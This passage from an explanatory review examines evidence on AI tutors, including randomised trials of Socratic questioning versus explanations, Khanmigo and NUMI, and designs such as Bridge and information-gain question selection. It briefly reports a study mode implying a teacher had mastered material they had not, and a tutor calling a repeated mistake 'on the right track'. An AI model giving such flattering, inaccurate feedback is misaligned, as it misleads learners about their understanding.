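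Students' accounts give both sides some support. In *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails* (2025), a programming chatbot had a "See Solution" button. Students most often said they used it when stuck or to verify their work, and several worked backwards from the solution to understand it. Others avoided it because it "felt a bit like cheating". But students' stated intentions don't reliably predict their behaviour. Of the 98 adolescents in *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), about 70% said beforehand that they wanted the AI to check their understanding, and 12% said they wanted just the final solutions. In the chats, 16% of requests sought a check and 21% sought an answer, according to provisional labels from a language model.

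Finished homework is also a poor guide to how students use a chatbot. In *What the submission does not show*, Kontorovich and Wallach (2026) compared 59 chats with the solutions that linear algebra students handed in. One student, Hanna, had to prove or disprove that any square matrix is the sum of an upper and a lower triangular matrix. She asked the chatbot to explain two terms, then made a conjecture and had the chatbot check it. She submitted a near copy of the chatbot's solution, so a teacher who saw only that would reasonably assume she had done none of the work. Ten of the 15 students who completed all three tasks changed their main way of using the chatbot between tasks, so it is risky to label a student an answer-seeker based on one assignment.

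Chat logs can show that Hanna did some thinking, but not what she could do the next day without help. StudyChat comes closer to showing that because it includes scores from exams taken without the chatbot. In one semester, students who mostly asked about code and concepts averaged 89 on the exams, while those who also had the chatbot write their reports averaged 84, but this grouping did not significantly improve predictions of students' scores. McNichols and colleagues also tested about 700 links between particular kinds of message and later scores and found 20 that were significant, fewer than the roughly 35 expected by chance.

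Lee and Park found that the amount of help students had received added almost nothing to predictions of their exam scores. But they could have missed harm from the help, because nearly everyone had received explanations and solutions, and few students had mostly been given hints for comparison. Stronger students may also ask different questions. To separate the tutor's effect from differences between students, researchers have to assign the type of help at random.

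## Randomised experiments with learners

Few experiments directly test whether questioning or diagnosing teaches more than explaining. Most compare an AI tutor with a textbook, a human tutor or no tutor, so they can show whether the AI helped or harmed learning, but not whether its questions contributed to the effect.

### Four kinds of feedback

Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, came closest. They recruited 400 American adults online who had just failed to write an equation for a fence around a rectangular field beside a river. The farmer has 200 feet of fencing and the river side needs none, so x + 2y = 200 is correct. Each person then practised on three new problems, which involved a gate, internal fences, and materials with different prices per foot. The researchers randomly assigned each person one kind of feedback for the whole session:

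| Feedback | What people got after a mistake | Score on practised skills | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The right equation | 41% | 6.8 |
| Generic explanation | The right equation, a prewritten explanation and a diagram | 48% | 6.8 |
| Personalised explanation | All of that, plus two or three sentences about their own error | 42% | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutoring | A chat in which an AI model asked guiding questions | 54% | 13.3 |

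The scores come from a test straight after the session, with harder versions of the three practice problems. The Socratic group scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) above the average of the two explanation groups. The researchers had predicted no benefit, so they weren't looking for this result. But it only just reached statistical significance (p = .048), and the Socratic group did no better on the test's other two questions. One was like the river problem, and the other combined several features, including one the practice problems hadn't covered.

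The 0.24 SD lead also depends on averaging the two explanation groups, and the personalised group's low score accounts for much of it. Compared with the generic explanation alone, a standard approach in educational software, the Socratic group led by 6 points, or about 0.16 SD. With about 100 people in each group, a difference that small could easily arise by chance.

The personalised group scored 6 points below the generic group, which is evidence against the idea that a tutor should explain each student's particular error. The difference was not statistically significant, but a benefit of more than about 0.1 SD would fall outside the margin of error. Sleeman's studies of human tutors also found no advantage for targeted remediation over reteaching.

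This evidence is not enough to dismiss diagnosis. The personal note was added to the generic explanation, so people had more to read and may have found much of it redundant. The model also wrote the note from a single wrong equation, without asking how the person had reached it. Finally, the notes pointed out faults in the equation, such as a missing term or a wrong coefficient, whereas a diagnosis would have to identify the belief that led the person to write that equation.

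### One conversation

A sample conversation in the paper shows the difference. In the problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard. One side of length x has a 10-foot gate that needs no fencing, so the correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. The participant wrote x + 2y = 500.

The participant could have written that because they forgot a side of the rectangle, thought a gate removes a whole side, or copied the form of the river problem from a few minutes earlier. The tutor didn't ask why they wrote it. It praised them for using x and y, which the problem required, and asked for the perimeter of a rectangle with no gate. The participant gave 2x + 2y = 500. This makes a forgotten side less likely, although the tutor would probably have asked the same question after almost any wrong answer.

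The tutor then asked how the gate changes the amount of fencing. The participant returned to x + 2y = 500, explaining that "we don't need that side so I removed one x". This revealed the misconception. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or only 10 feet of it, and how to write the length of that side with only the opening subtracted. The participant then gave the correct equation.

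The last question depends on a diagnosis, because it would make little sense to someone who had simply forgotten a side. But the tutor got the diagnosis partly by luck, since the participant volunteered a reason when asked about fencing. The tutor's instructions were to withhold the answer and lead people to it through smaller questions, and they didn't mention finding the cause of an error. In the last question, the tutor also comes close to answer handover by telling the participant to subtract 10 feet from one side.

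The tutor was also polite about wrong answers, telling the participant they were "definitely on the right track" just after they returned to their original mistake. But it could not have accepted the wrong equation, because a separate program checked each equation and passed the result to the model. This removed the risk of sycophancy about the answer, which a general chatbot has to avoid without such a check.

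Across the whole Socratic group, people reached a correct equation during the chat after 131 of 206 errors (64%). If they hadn't reached one after six replies, the tutor gave the answer and explained it. People who corrected more of their errors did better on the test, but that doesn't show that correcting errors raised their scores. Someone who understands more to begin with will find it easier both to follow a hint and to pass the test.

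### What else differed

Socratic tutoring took nearly twice as long as either explanation. The generic group finished three problems in under seven minutes and could have done almost three more in the time the Socratic group took. Extra practice might have raised their scores at least as much as the questions did. Asher and colleagues expect that questions would still work better for people with large gaps in their knowledge, but they haven't tested this.

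The Socratic group could also try again after a mistake, while everyone else moved on to the next problem. The messages they received were also shorter and friendlier. Any of these differences could explain the gain. A program that displayed only "not quite, try again" would offer the second chance without a language model.

The Socratic group found the session more interesting and less frustrating than the explanation groups did, and rated the feedback as more helpful (by 0.34 SD), even though the session took longer. This is surprising, since users often prefer quick answers. But they gave these ratings after the session, when most of them had already solved something with the tutor's help. This fits the idea that people judge a question to be worse than an explanation mainly when they haven't yet seen the student answer it.

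Ratings were less reliable for explanations. People rated the personalised explanation as more helpful than the generic one (4.8 versus 4.4 on a six-point scale), although the group that received it scored lower on the test.

The participants were paid adults working alone for about 20 minutes, and nobody retested them later. Children in a classroom may be less willing to answer six questions about a fence.

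### Questions after a mistake in school

Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, ran a similar comparison with more than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The pupils spent one maths lesson on a practice platform called NUMI and took a short test about a week later. When they made a mistake, pupils without AI saw a generic worked solution, while those with AI got an interactive walkthrough of the solution and could ask for more explanation of any step.

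The researchers also randomly assigned half the pupils to a "mastery" rule, which required three correct answers in a row before moving on. They reasoned that pupils who can skip ahead after a mistake have little reason to use the help properly.

Among pupils under the mastery rule, those with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They needed about one fewer attempt to reach a correct answer, but took almost three minutes longer. In the test a week later, 40.2% of them answered the question on the first exercise correctly, compared with 37.0% of those without AI. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = .065). The two groups did about equally well on the matching question from a topic they hadn't practised, so the AI group probably weren't just better at tests.

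An improvement of three points is sizeable for a single lesson. Pupils with neither AI nor the mastery rule did only about four points better on the first exercise they had practised than on the equivalent one they hadn't. Without the mastery rule, the AI made almost no difference to scores on the later test.

NUMI deals with the time problem better than the online experiment does, because everyone had the same lesson. Pupils with AI spent longer on the first exercise and had less time for the second, so some of the gain on the first may have come at the expense of the second.

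The AI version also had a "Help me get started" button, which pupils could use before trying a problem. It offered two first steps, one correct and one based on a plausible misconception. A pupil who chose the wrong step revealed something about their thinking, and NUMI explained why that step was wrong. The researchers estimate that this button accounts for most of the AI's benefit after a mistake on the first question. After a mistake on the second question, the AI version kept an advantage of 5.9 points even under their most cautious assumptions.

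The walkthrough did less diagnosis than the button. In a screenshot reproduced by FutureEd, the tutor encourages a pupil to pick a step of 8¼ ÷ 3¾ to review in more detail. The pupil still has to work out where they went wrong, which is hard if they don't know they have a misconception. So the trial gives some support for an interactive explanation over a printed one, but little evidence about finding the cause of an error.

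The study also shows that success in practice can be a poor measure of learning. Among pupils without AI, the mastery rule raised the share who got three correct answers in a row on the first exercise by 29 percentage points. A week later, pupils under the rule did no better on the test than those who had been free to move on.

### Help that students have to ask for

In both of those experiments, students received help without asking for it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the largest school trial of an AI tutor, which tested Khan Academy's practice platform and its tutor, Khanmigo, over two years in 18 middle schools, also in Hamilton County. The researchers randomly chose which grades in each school would use both in daily remedial maths sessions. Khanmigo withholds answers and asks guiding questions, but for most of the trial pupils had to click to open it.

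Maths scores rose by 0.06 standard deviations a year on average. The effect was 0.02 in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 in the second. Oreopoulos and Low point out that Khan Academy practice without an AI tutor has produced similar gains.

The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from Khanmigo, because pupils with it also got a different practice program. Many pupils in the comparison grades used other maths software, and only four of the 18 schools reported using none in those pupils' sessions. Among pupils with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills tended to make more progress. Once the researchers accounted for the number of skills mastered, pupils who chatted more with the tutor did no better.

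In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasises a larger estimate, 0.14 SD, for the effect of taking part for the whole of the second year. This estimate scales up the average effect to account for the many pupils who left the remedial sessions as they improved, and it assumes that the programme did not help them after they left. Pupils who took part fully might still have ignored the tutor during the sessions.

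Most of them did ignore it most of the time. In the second year, 96% of pupils messaged Khanmigo at least once. But the median pupil messaged it in only 17% of the practice sessions in which they made a mistake. The researchers sorted the messages by type:

| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to Khanmigo's question, without an explanation | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
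| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Minimal effort, such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off-task | 9.3% |

The short answers may still help a tutor diagnose errors. In one exchange, which the researchers paraphrased, Khanmigo asked how a pupil had got 48, and the pupil typed "6 x 8". That one question was enough to show that the pupil had found the area of a rectangle when the problem was about a triangle. Khanmigo then asked what to do next for a triangle.

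Other pupils had given up. One asked Khanmigo to just give them the answer, since they had already got the problem wrong and saw no point in doing it again. A diagnostic question offers that pupil nothing, because the platform has already recorded the mistake. NUMI's mastery rule gave pupils a reason to care about the next problem, which may be why its AI seemed to help only under that rule.

Khan Academy began opening the chat window automatically in January 2026, but the researchers found no detectable change in how often pupils sent messages after a mistake. The trial is therefore a fair test of offering struggling pupils a tutor that asks questions, but so few of them answered that it provides only weak evidence on whether being questioned helps.

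### When the AI will give the answer

Students use chatbots that solve problems for them, but they may learn less. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues had about 1,000 high-school pupils practise maths with their textbook and notes, with unrestricted GPT-4, or with a version of GPT-4 designed to give hints instead of answers.

Both kinds of AI helped pupils solve more practice problems, and the hint-giving version helped most. On a later exam without AI, pupils who had used unrestricted GPT-4 scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. Pupils who had used the hint-giving version showed almost none of this harm, but they learned no more than pupils with a textbook.

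This is the best-known evidence for withholding answers, and it supports that advice well. But it doesn't show that hints teach better than ordinary practice, let alone that diagnosis does. It's unclear why hints improved practice but not exam results. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that pupils may have lost interest once they realised the tutor wouldn't give them the answers. The hints may also have helped pupils through problems they would otherwise have had to work out themselves.

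In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading. AI assistance improved their immediate performance. Here too, people did worse alone after the researchers took the AI away, and they gave up sooner.

But unrestricted help doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn a new topic with or without AI. Students with AI scored 0.25 SD higher, and the advantage remained a week later. Part of the gain came from students spending less time writing and more time looking for information.

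Fischer, Rau and Rilke, in *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, found a similar gain of 0.23 SD among 334 university students preparing for an exam with money at stake. They also tested whether students should work alone first. Students who had an AI tutor throughout a 25-minute session with an economics text did 0.21 SD better than those who had to read by themselves for the first 10 minutes.

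That doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to make students try before they get help. The students who had to wait read alone for 10 minutes instead of attempting a problem, so they produced no wrong answers for a tutor to respond to. They also got less time with the tutor.

The two sets of results may differ because of what the students were doing. A pupil practising a method can copy a finished solution and skip the work they would have learned from. Someone reading about an unfamiliar subject has no answer to copy, and an explanation may give them the knowledge they lack. The trials also differ in length, subject and the students' ages, so this is only a plausible reading.

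### Tutors added to whole courses

The effects of AI in entire university courses have been even less consistent. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a trial that the education researcher Jing Liu led at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. He randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add the university's own AI assistant to their classes, in subjects from English to biology. The other 15 taught the same courses without it.

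The assistant reduced students' engagement and grades. With only 30 professors, though, a few unusual classes could strongly influence the result. Grades also reflect everything a student does in a course, so they can't show what went wrong when a student made a mistake and turned to the assistant.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found nearly the opposite. Instructors designed their own ways of using AI in their teaching, and their students scored 0.32 SD higher on exams than students in other classes, after adjusting for each class's past results. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59 SD. Students couldn't use AI in most of the exams, which were supervised and on paper.

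Instructors may know how to make AI useful for their own students, but the two trials can't establish this because they differed in much more than who designed the tools. Neither trial randomly varied whether the AI asked questions or explained, so they provide stronger evidence against generalising from one AI tutor to another than about the best way to respond to an error.

### AI tutors against human tutors

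Some of the most encouraging results come from trials that compare AI with people. Google and the maths platform Eedi ran one such trial in 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. According to Oreopoulos and Low, the platform opened a chat when a pupil's answer to a diagnostic question revealed a misconception. It then randomly chose whether a human tutor wrote the messages or Google's LearnLM drafted them for a human tutor to check. In both cases, pupils believed they were talking to a person.

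After chatting with LearnLM, pupils got the original question right 93.0% of the time, compared with 91.2% after chatting with human tutors. On the first question of a new topic, the figures were 66.2% and 60.7%. The researchers estimated a probability of about 94% that LearnLM was better on this second measure. The tutors who checked LearnLM's 3,617 messages found factual errors in about 0.1% of them.

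No More Marking, a British assessment company, stresses in a blog post that LearnLM asked questions to check pupils' understanding, and asked more when an answer showed that they hadn't understood. That is close to what people want from an AI tutor. The platform had already done some of the diagnosis by choosing a question whose wrong answers point to particular misconceptions.

Both the AI and the human tutors began with a diagnosis, so the trial can't show what the diagnosis contributed. It shows that a supervised AI can conduct this kind of conversation about as well as a trained person, and perhaps slightly better. The pupils' success on the next topic is also a short-term measure, and is weak evidence of what they remembered at the end of the year.

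*StudentBench* (2026) compares AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American test for admission to postgraduate study, and reports equivalent learning gains. The AI tutors used just two prompts, one for planning the lesson and one for tutoring. "Equivalent" means that the difference is probably smaller than 0.25 SD in either direction. The difference could therefore still be as large as the one between Socratic tutoring and explanations in the fencing experiment.

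Oreopoulos and colleagues describe a trial of Tutor CoPilot, an AI tool that suggests replies to human tutors during a session. Tutors who had it asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers. Their students were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gains were largest for the students of weaker tutors. This is some of the better evidence that guiding questions help, because both groups had human tutors, but the suggestions may also have improved the tutors' explanations.

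### Isolating diagnosis

The trials in which students practised on set problems differ in several ways at once:

| Trial | Who started the help | Attempt required first | Answers withheld | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asher and colleagues, Socratic tutor | Program | Yes | For up to six replies | 0.24 SD better than explanations |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, NUMI with mastery rule | Program after a mistake, or pupil through the hint button | Only for the walkthrough | Yes | 3.1 points better than worked solutions after a week (p = .065) |
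| Google and Eedi | Program | Yes | Tutor mainly asked questions | At least as good as human tutors |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Khanmigo | Mostly the pupil | No | Yes | 0.06 SD a year, against usual remedial lessons |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint-giving GPT-4 | Pupil | No | Yes | No better than a textbook |
| Bastani and colleagues, unrestricted GPT-4 | Pupil | No | No | 17% worse than a textbook |

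The three tutors that stepped in after a mistake have more promising results than the three that mostly waited for pupils to ask. Khanmigo and the hint-giving version of GPT-4 both withheld answers, which seems to prevent harm but doesn't guarantee a benefit. This pattern comes from six rows with five different comparison groups, so it is suggestive at best, but it supports automatic help after an attempt more than any particular way of questioning.

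None of these trials compares a tutor that works out the cause of an error with one that asks equally good questions without working out the cause. The personalised explanations in the fencing experiment came closest to varying the diagnosis alone, and they didn't help. But each explanation relied on a single answer to identify a fault in the equation, and people had no chance to use the information on the same problem.

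A tutor can also use what it learns about a student to choose the next problem. The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes a trial with nearly 800 Taiwanese high-school students learning Python. They all had the same AI tutor, which didn't give away answers. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. A separate algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the other half, based on the student's earlier answers, code edits and conversations with the tutor.

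The students with personalised problems did better on the final exam. The researchers described the difference as equivalent to six to nine months of extra schooling, which is hard to believe for a five-month after-school course. The tutor's inventor, Angel Chung, called the conversion "not a perfect estimate". Still, unlike most others, the trial kept the tutor the same and varied only how the system used information about the student. The system estimated how hard a problem each student could manage, which is a much coarser judgement than finding the mistaken rule behind an answer.

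A follow-up to the fencing experiment could test diagnosis directly. Asher and colleagues suggest comparing their tutor with questions written in advance. Everyone who got the gate problem wrong could receive the same number of questions and attempts. One group would get a fixed list of questions, starting with the perimeter of a plain rectangle. For the other, the tutor would first find out whether the person had forgotten a side or thought the gate removed one, and then choose questions to match. If both groups learned equally well, the benefit of Socratic tutoring would come from trying again with some help rather than from diagnosis.

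Such an experiment would have to be large. Researchers need roughly 270 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 SD, and the fencing experiment had about 100. The gap between well-chosen questions and a sensible fixed list is probably smaller than the gap between questions and a printed explanation. If the smaller gap were 0.1 SD, each group would need nearly 1,600 people.

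## Designs that make a tutor diagnose before it explains

Developers can change how a tutor responds to errors without retraining its model. They can write better instructions, make the model work out the error in a separate step before it replies, or use ordinary software to control when the model may help. The big AI companies' study modes rely heavily on telling a model to guide students with questions, but finding out why a student went wrong takes more specific design.

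### Study modes

A Socratic prompt instructs the model, before the student's first message, to lead the student to the answer with questions. Anthropic launched its version, Learning mode, for universities in April 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) gives "How would you approach this problem?" as an example question. OpenAI's study mode followed in July and Google's Guided Learning in August. Anthropic then opened Learning mode to all Claude users, according to Engadget's *Anthropic brings Claude's learning mode to regular users and devs*.

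Northeastern University's *System Instructions for a Claude Learning Mode Project* (2025) reproduces the instructions Claude supplied for a calculus course. Claude should use leading questions, not solve homework problems directly, and balance Socratic dialogue with direct instruction. If a student is struggling, it should break ideas into simpler parts, use analogies and suggest a different approach when one explanation isn't working. The instructions don't include finding out what the student has misunderstood.

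These instructions call for trying another explanation, which may be why Claude kept re-explaining when Perczel and colleagues acted confused in their informal tests, though the version they tested may have had different instructions. All three companies' modes also tended to ask multiple-choice questions, usually with three options. Such a question can diagnose an error if each wrong option matches a misconception, but a student who guesses among three options will be right a third of the time. Replies seemed to get longer as conversations went on. The researchers suspect that instructions lose influence as the conversation takes up more of the text the model is processing.

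OpenAI acknowledged some of these limits at the start. According to its *Introducing study mode* (2025), the feature ran on custom instructions, which OpenAI could revise quickly in response to feedback. In exchange, the company accepted some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes, and it planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. Google had already built Guided Learning on models trained further for teaching because better prompting alone wasn't enough, according to Heymans (2025) in *Guided Learning in Gemini*. Perczel and colleagues still saw much the same habits in all three.

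Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) describes the mixed results of a college writing teacher who had used study mode since its launch. The teacher deliberately wrote 0.000084 as 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ instead of 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. Study mode noticed the mistake and gave step-by-step guidance on correcting it. A real student might have got −7 by counting every digit, including the zero before the decimal point, or by losing count. A list of correct steps would be the same for either error.

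Study mode did worse with an essay. It said it wouldn't write the essay, but offered a list of arguments to choose from and a thesis statement with blanks to fill in. It later rewrote the teacher's opening paragraph as an "example". In some sessions it implied that the teacher had mastered material they clearly hadn't.

By late 2026, the companies had made these modes easier to find and, in some cases, harder to avoid. Phillips (2026), in *Designing responsible AI for learning*, announced that Google was bringing Guided Learning to Search and Google Classroom. According to OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, parents can schedule "study hours" for teenagers' accounts, during which new chats start in study mode. Some universities can require study mode for ordinary chats. These controls address one weakness of an optional mode, that a student who just wants the answer can leave it off.

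The same help page lists questions that study mode may ask, including where the student got stuck and what step they would try next. The student's answer to either could reveal an error. But the page warns that study mode sometimes gives a direct answer. At launch, Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reported that a student who demanded the answer would get a reminder that working it out is a better way to learn.

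An instruction aimed at diagnosis would have to be more specific, for example: "Before explaining, list the mistakes that could have produced this answer. If more than one fits, set a problem on which each would lead to a different answer." Detailed instructions greatly reduced over-help in TutorMoments, so a capable model might well follow this one. But it could also reply without making the list, especially late in a long conversation. Splitting the task into separate steps makes the list harder to skip.

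### Deciding before writing

Bridge, an early design of this kind, makes the tutor take three decisions before it writes anything. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making*. They interviewed four expert maths tutors about how they respond to mistakes, and turned the answers into these steps:

1. **Infer the type of error.** The options include a guess, a careless mistake, a misinterpretation and "not sure".
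2. **Choose a strategy**, such as asking a question, giving a hint, simplifying the problem, setting a similar one or explaining a concept.
3. **Choose an intention**, such as diagnosing the mistake, hinting at it, correcting it or motivating the student.

Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 17 = 45. A tutor using Bridge could choose "not sure" as the error type, a similar problem as the strategy, and diagnosis as the intention, and might then ask for 54 − 28. The intention matters because one strategy can serve several purposes. A tutor that sets a similar problem only for practice could choose 67 − 24, which needs no borrowing, so the pupil would get it right whichever borrowing mistake led to 45.

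Bridge's error types are broad, and neither subtraction error has its own label. The tutor can also choose "careless" without evidence. When Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 an expert's decisions for a conversation, raters preferred its replies to the ones it wrote without those decisions. Random decisions made the replies much worse. So the extra steps help only if the tutor makes sensible choices at each one.

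Experts may not be able to put everything they do into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to infer experts' steps from their replies. The researchers gave 320 of the conversations collected for Bridge to GPT-4o. Each conversation ended with a mistake by a pupil in grades 1 to 5 and came with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's alternative. In one, a pupil said that Mike would have 10 cookies left if he started with 4 and ate 3. The novice wrote "good try" and awarded a point, while the expert suggested drawing 4 cookies and erasing 3.

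GPT-4o listed eight steps, in which the tutor identifies the mistake, acknowledges the pupil's effort, clarifies the concept, asks probing questions, gives an example, encourages another attempt, checks understanding and ends with encouragement.

The researchers then had GPT-4o reply to 122 other mistakes with these steps, with Bridge's steps or with no guidance. It also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. On average, Bridge's steps raised the score by 0.47 points and the new steps raised it by 0.72. The difference between the two sets of steps was statistically significant overall, but not for usefulness:

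| Quality of the reply | Lead of the new steps over Bridge's |
|---|---|
| Caring | 0.45 |
| Usefulness | 0.17 (p = .063) |
| Sounding human | 0.12 |

People showed a similar pattern. In an online experiment, 456 adults who had never tutored maths replied to pupils' mistakes after seeing one of several sets of guidance or none. Those who saw the new steps came 0.52 points closer to the experts' scores than those who saw Bridge's steps. The improvement was significant for caring but not for usefulness. About 60% of their replies opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try".

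The new steps may be worse for diagnosis, because the tutor clarifies the concept before asking any questions. The scoring couldn't detect this because every test ended with the tutor's reply, before the pupil could answer. GPT-4o's scores also matched those of experienced tutors less closely for usefulness (correlation 0.54) than for caring (0.79). The main results held when Cho and colleagues used other models, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o was just giving higher scores to its own style.

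Both sets of steps can miss the cause of a pupil's error, as one of their examples shows. A pupil says that 6 × 9 + 2 is 99. Without guidance, GPT-4o replies that it sees where the confusion might have come from, then works out that the answer is 56. A guided reply asks the pupil to calculate 6 × 9 and then add 2. The pupil does the work in the guided version, but neither reply asks how the pupil got 99.

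### Planning a series of questions

Bridge plans one reply at a time. *Instruct, Not Assist* (Kargupta, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes TreeInstruct, which plans a series of questions to help students debug code. TreeInstruct starts with a list of things the student must understand to fix the program, and tracks which ones the student has grasped.

One model asks about an item on the list, and a second judges the answer. If the answer is wrong, the first model asks another question at the same level. If the answer is right but the student hasn't grasped the point, the next question goes deeper. Once the student has grasped it, the system moves to the next item. The questions form a tree, and the student's answers determine the path through it.

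For subtraction, the list might be "knows when to borrow" and "reduces the tens after borrowing". The tutor could first ask what to do when the top digit is too small. A pupil who swaps the digits would reveal the error, while one who borrows would move on to the second item. The tutor would find each pupil's error without having to name it in advance.

TreeInstruct did better than the systems its developers compared it with, both on programs with one bug and on a new set of 150 programs with several bugs each. But only five students tried it. It was also given a description of the bugs, so it had to find out what the student understood but not what was wrong with the code. And checking items in order can be slow if the student's only gap is at the end of the list.

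### Choosing the most informative question

A tutor can save time by choosing the question whose answer will tell it most about the error. Information theory provides a way to measure this. If the tutor gives each possible error *e* a probability *p*(*e*), its uncertainty, or entropy, is:

H(E) = −Σ *p*(*e*) log₂ *p*(*e*)

The unit is the bit. Two equally likely errors give an uncertainty of 1 bit, the same as a fair coin toss, and certainty gives 0. The expected information gain of a question *q* is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after hearing the answer *a*:

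IG(*q*) = H(E) − Σ P(*a* | *q*) H(E | *a*, *q*)

Suppose the pupil who wrote 45 either takes the smaller digit from the larger or borrows without reducing the tens, and the two errors are equally likely. If the tutor sets 52 − 17 again, both errors produce 45. The uncertainty is still 1 bit, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If the tutor sets 54 − 28, the first error produces 34 and the second produces 36. Either answer identifies the error, so the gain is 1 − (½ × 0 + ½ × 0) = 1 bit.

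The calculation changes if the 45 might have been a slip. Suppose each error has a probability of 40%, and there is a 20% chance that the pupil knows the method and will get the next problem right:

| Next problem | Smaller from larger | Tens not reduced | Slip | Gain with two errors | Gain if a slip is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 17 again | 45 | 45 | 35 | 0 bits | 0.72 bits |
| 67 − 24 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
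| 54 − 28 | 34 | 36 | 26 | 1 bit | 1.52 bits |

Repeating the problem is now worth something, because it can catch a slip, but 54 − 28 is still better.

Real pupils are less consistent than this. Suppose that one time in ten, a pupil with either error gives the answer that the other error predicts. The information gained from 54 − 28 then falls from 1 bit to 0.53, and an answer of 34 makes the tutor only 90% sure which error the pupil has. A second answer that fits the same error would raise this to about 99%.

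A language model could suggest possible errors, or a retrieval system could find them in a list of known misconceptions. Ordinary code could then work out the answer each error would produce on hundreds of subtraction problems and pick the best problem. In subjects where code can't predict an answer, the model would have to predict it, and models have been poor at reproducing real pupils' mistakes. The formula also covers only the errors on the list. If no listed error produces the pupil's answer, such as 82 for 54 − 28, the tutor should ask how they got it instead of choosing the nearest match.

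Questions can also turn into a guessing game, where the pupil tries answers until the tutor approves. The answer to a calculation is harder to guess than the answer to a multiple-choice question, and a pupil is unlikely to reach 34 by chance. Even so, students may resist a long series of questions, as some seemed to in the biochemistry course described earlier. This favours asking one or two well-chosen questions over a long exchange.

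### Rules in the software around the model

Software should control when the tutor starts helping, since instructions to wait had no effect on GPT-5.2 in INT-BENCH. It can keep the chat closed until the student submits an attempt. The tutor then has an answer to examine, and the student can't begin by asking for the solution.

There is some evidence that attempting a problem first helps in its own right. Sinha and Kapur (2021) pooled 53 studies in *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* and found that students who tried problems before a lesson did 0.36 SD better than students who had the lesson first. All the students eventually got the lesson, so these studies don't support withholding an explanation altogether.

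A pupil can get around the rule by typing any number. Asking the pupil for each step, as the cognitive tutors did, makes this harder and provides more evidence about the error. Pupils who can't begin need a different prompt, such as NUMI's choice between two first steps.

Software can also start a chat automatically after a wrong answer, so pupils don't have to recognise that they need help. Most of the more promising trials worked this way. But Khan Academy's experience with Khanmigo suggests that this isn't enough if pupils have no reason to reply.

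Limiting the length of replies leaves more of the conversation to the student. Prompts didn't reliably keep replies short for Polygence, so the software could check each reply and send long ones back to the model to shorten. A short reply can still give away the answer, so a second check could look for the answer ("35") or the decisive step before the student sees the reply. The limit should apply only to what the student reads, so the model still has room to reason.

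Finally, the software can end each session by closing the chat and setting a new problem. After practice on 52 − 17, the pupil might get 71 − 34. The correct answer is 37, while taking the smaller digit from the larger gives 43 and failing to reduce the tens gives 47. The pupil's answer shows whether they have learned the method and, if not, suggests which error remains. The pupil also has less reason to extract answers from the tutor earlier in the session, since a copied 35 won't help with the new problem.

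### When to explain straight away

Someone new to a method can learn more from studying a solution than from struggling to find one. In *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra*, Sweller and Cooper (1985) found that students who studied worked examples later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors than students who had practised by solving problems. The advantage didn't extend to problems with a different structure. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect*, Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues (2003) describe how such guidance becomes less useful as learners gain knowledge, and can even hinder them.

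Vanacore and colleagues report that when a student is stuck, expert human tutors take over the parts the student can't yet manage, often by giving a worked example or an explanation. Explanations work better when students put them into their own words than when they just read them.

A simple calculation helps to decide whether a question is worth its time. Let *s* be the chance that a pupil learns the method from help aimed at their actual error, and *g* the chance that they learn it from a good generic explanation. Let *r* be the chance that the question identifies the error, and *c* the learning the pupil loses by spending time on it. If the tutor falls back on the generic explanation whenever the question fails, asking first is better when:

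*r*(*s* − *g*) > *c*

Suppose *s* is 0.8, *g* is 0.7 and *c* is 0.05 (invented numbers). If the question always identifies the error, it adds 0.10, which is more than *c*, so it is worth asking. If it works only 40% of the time because pupils ignore it or shrug, it adds 0.04, which is less than *c*, so the tutor should explain. Nobody has measured these values for an AI tutor. Sleeman's studies suggest that *s* and *g* may be close for rules and procedures, while Nicolson's suggest that the gap could be larger for weak pupils.

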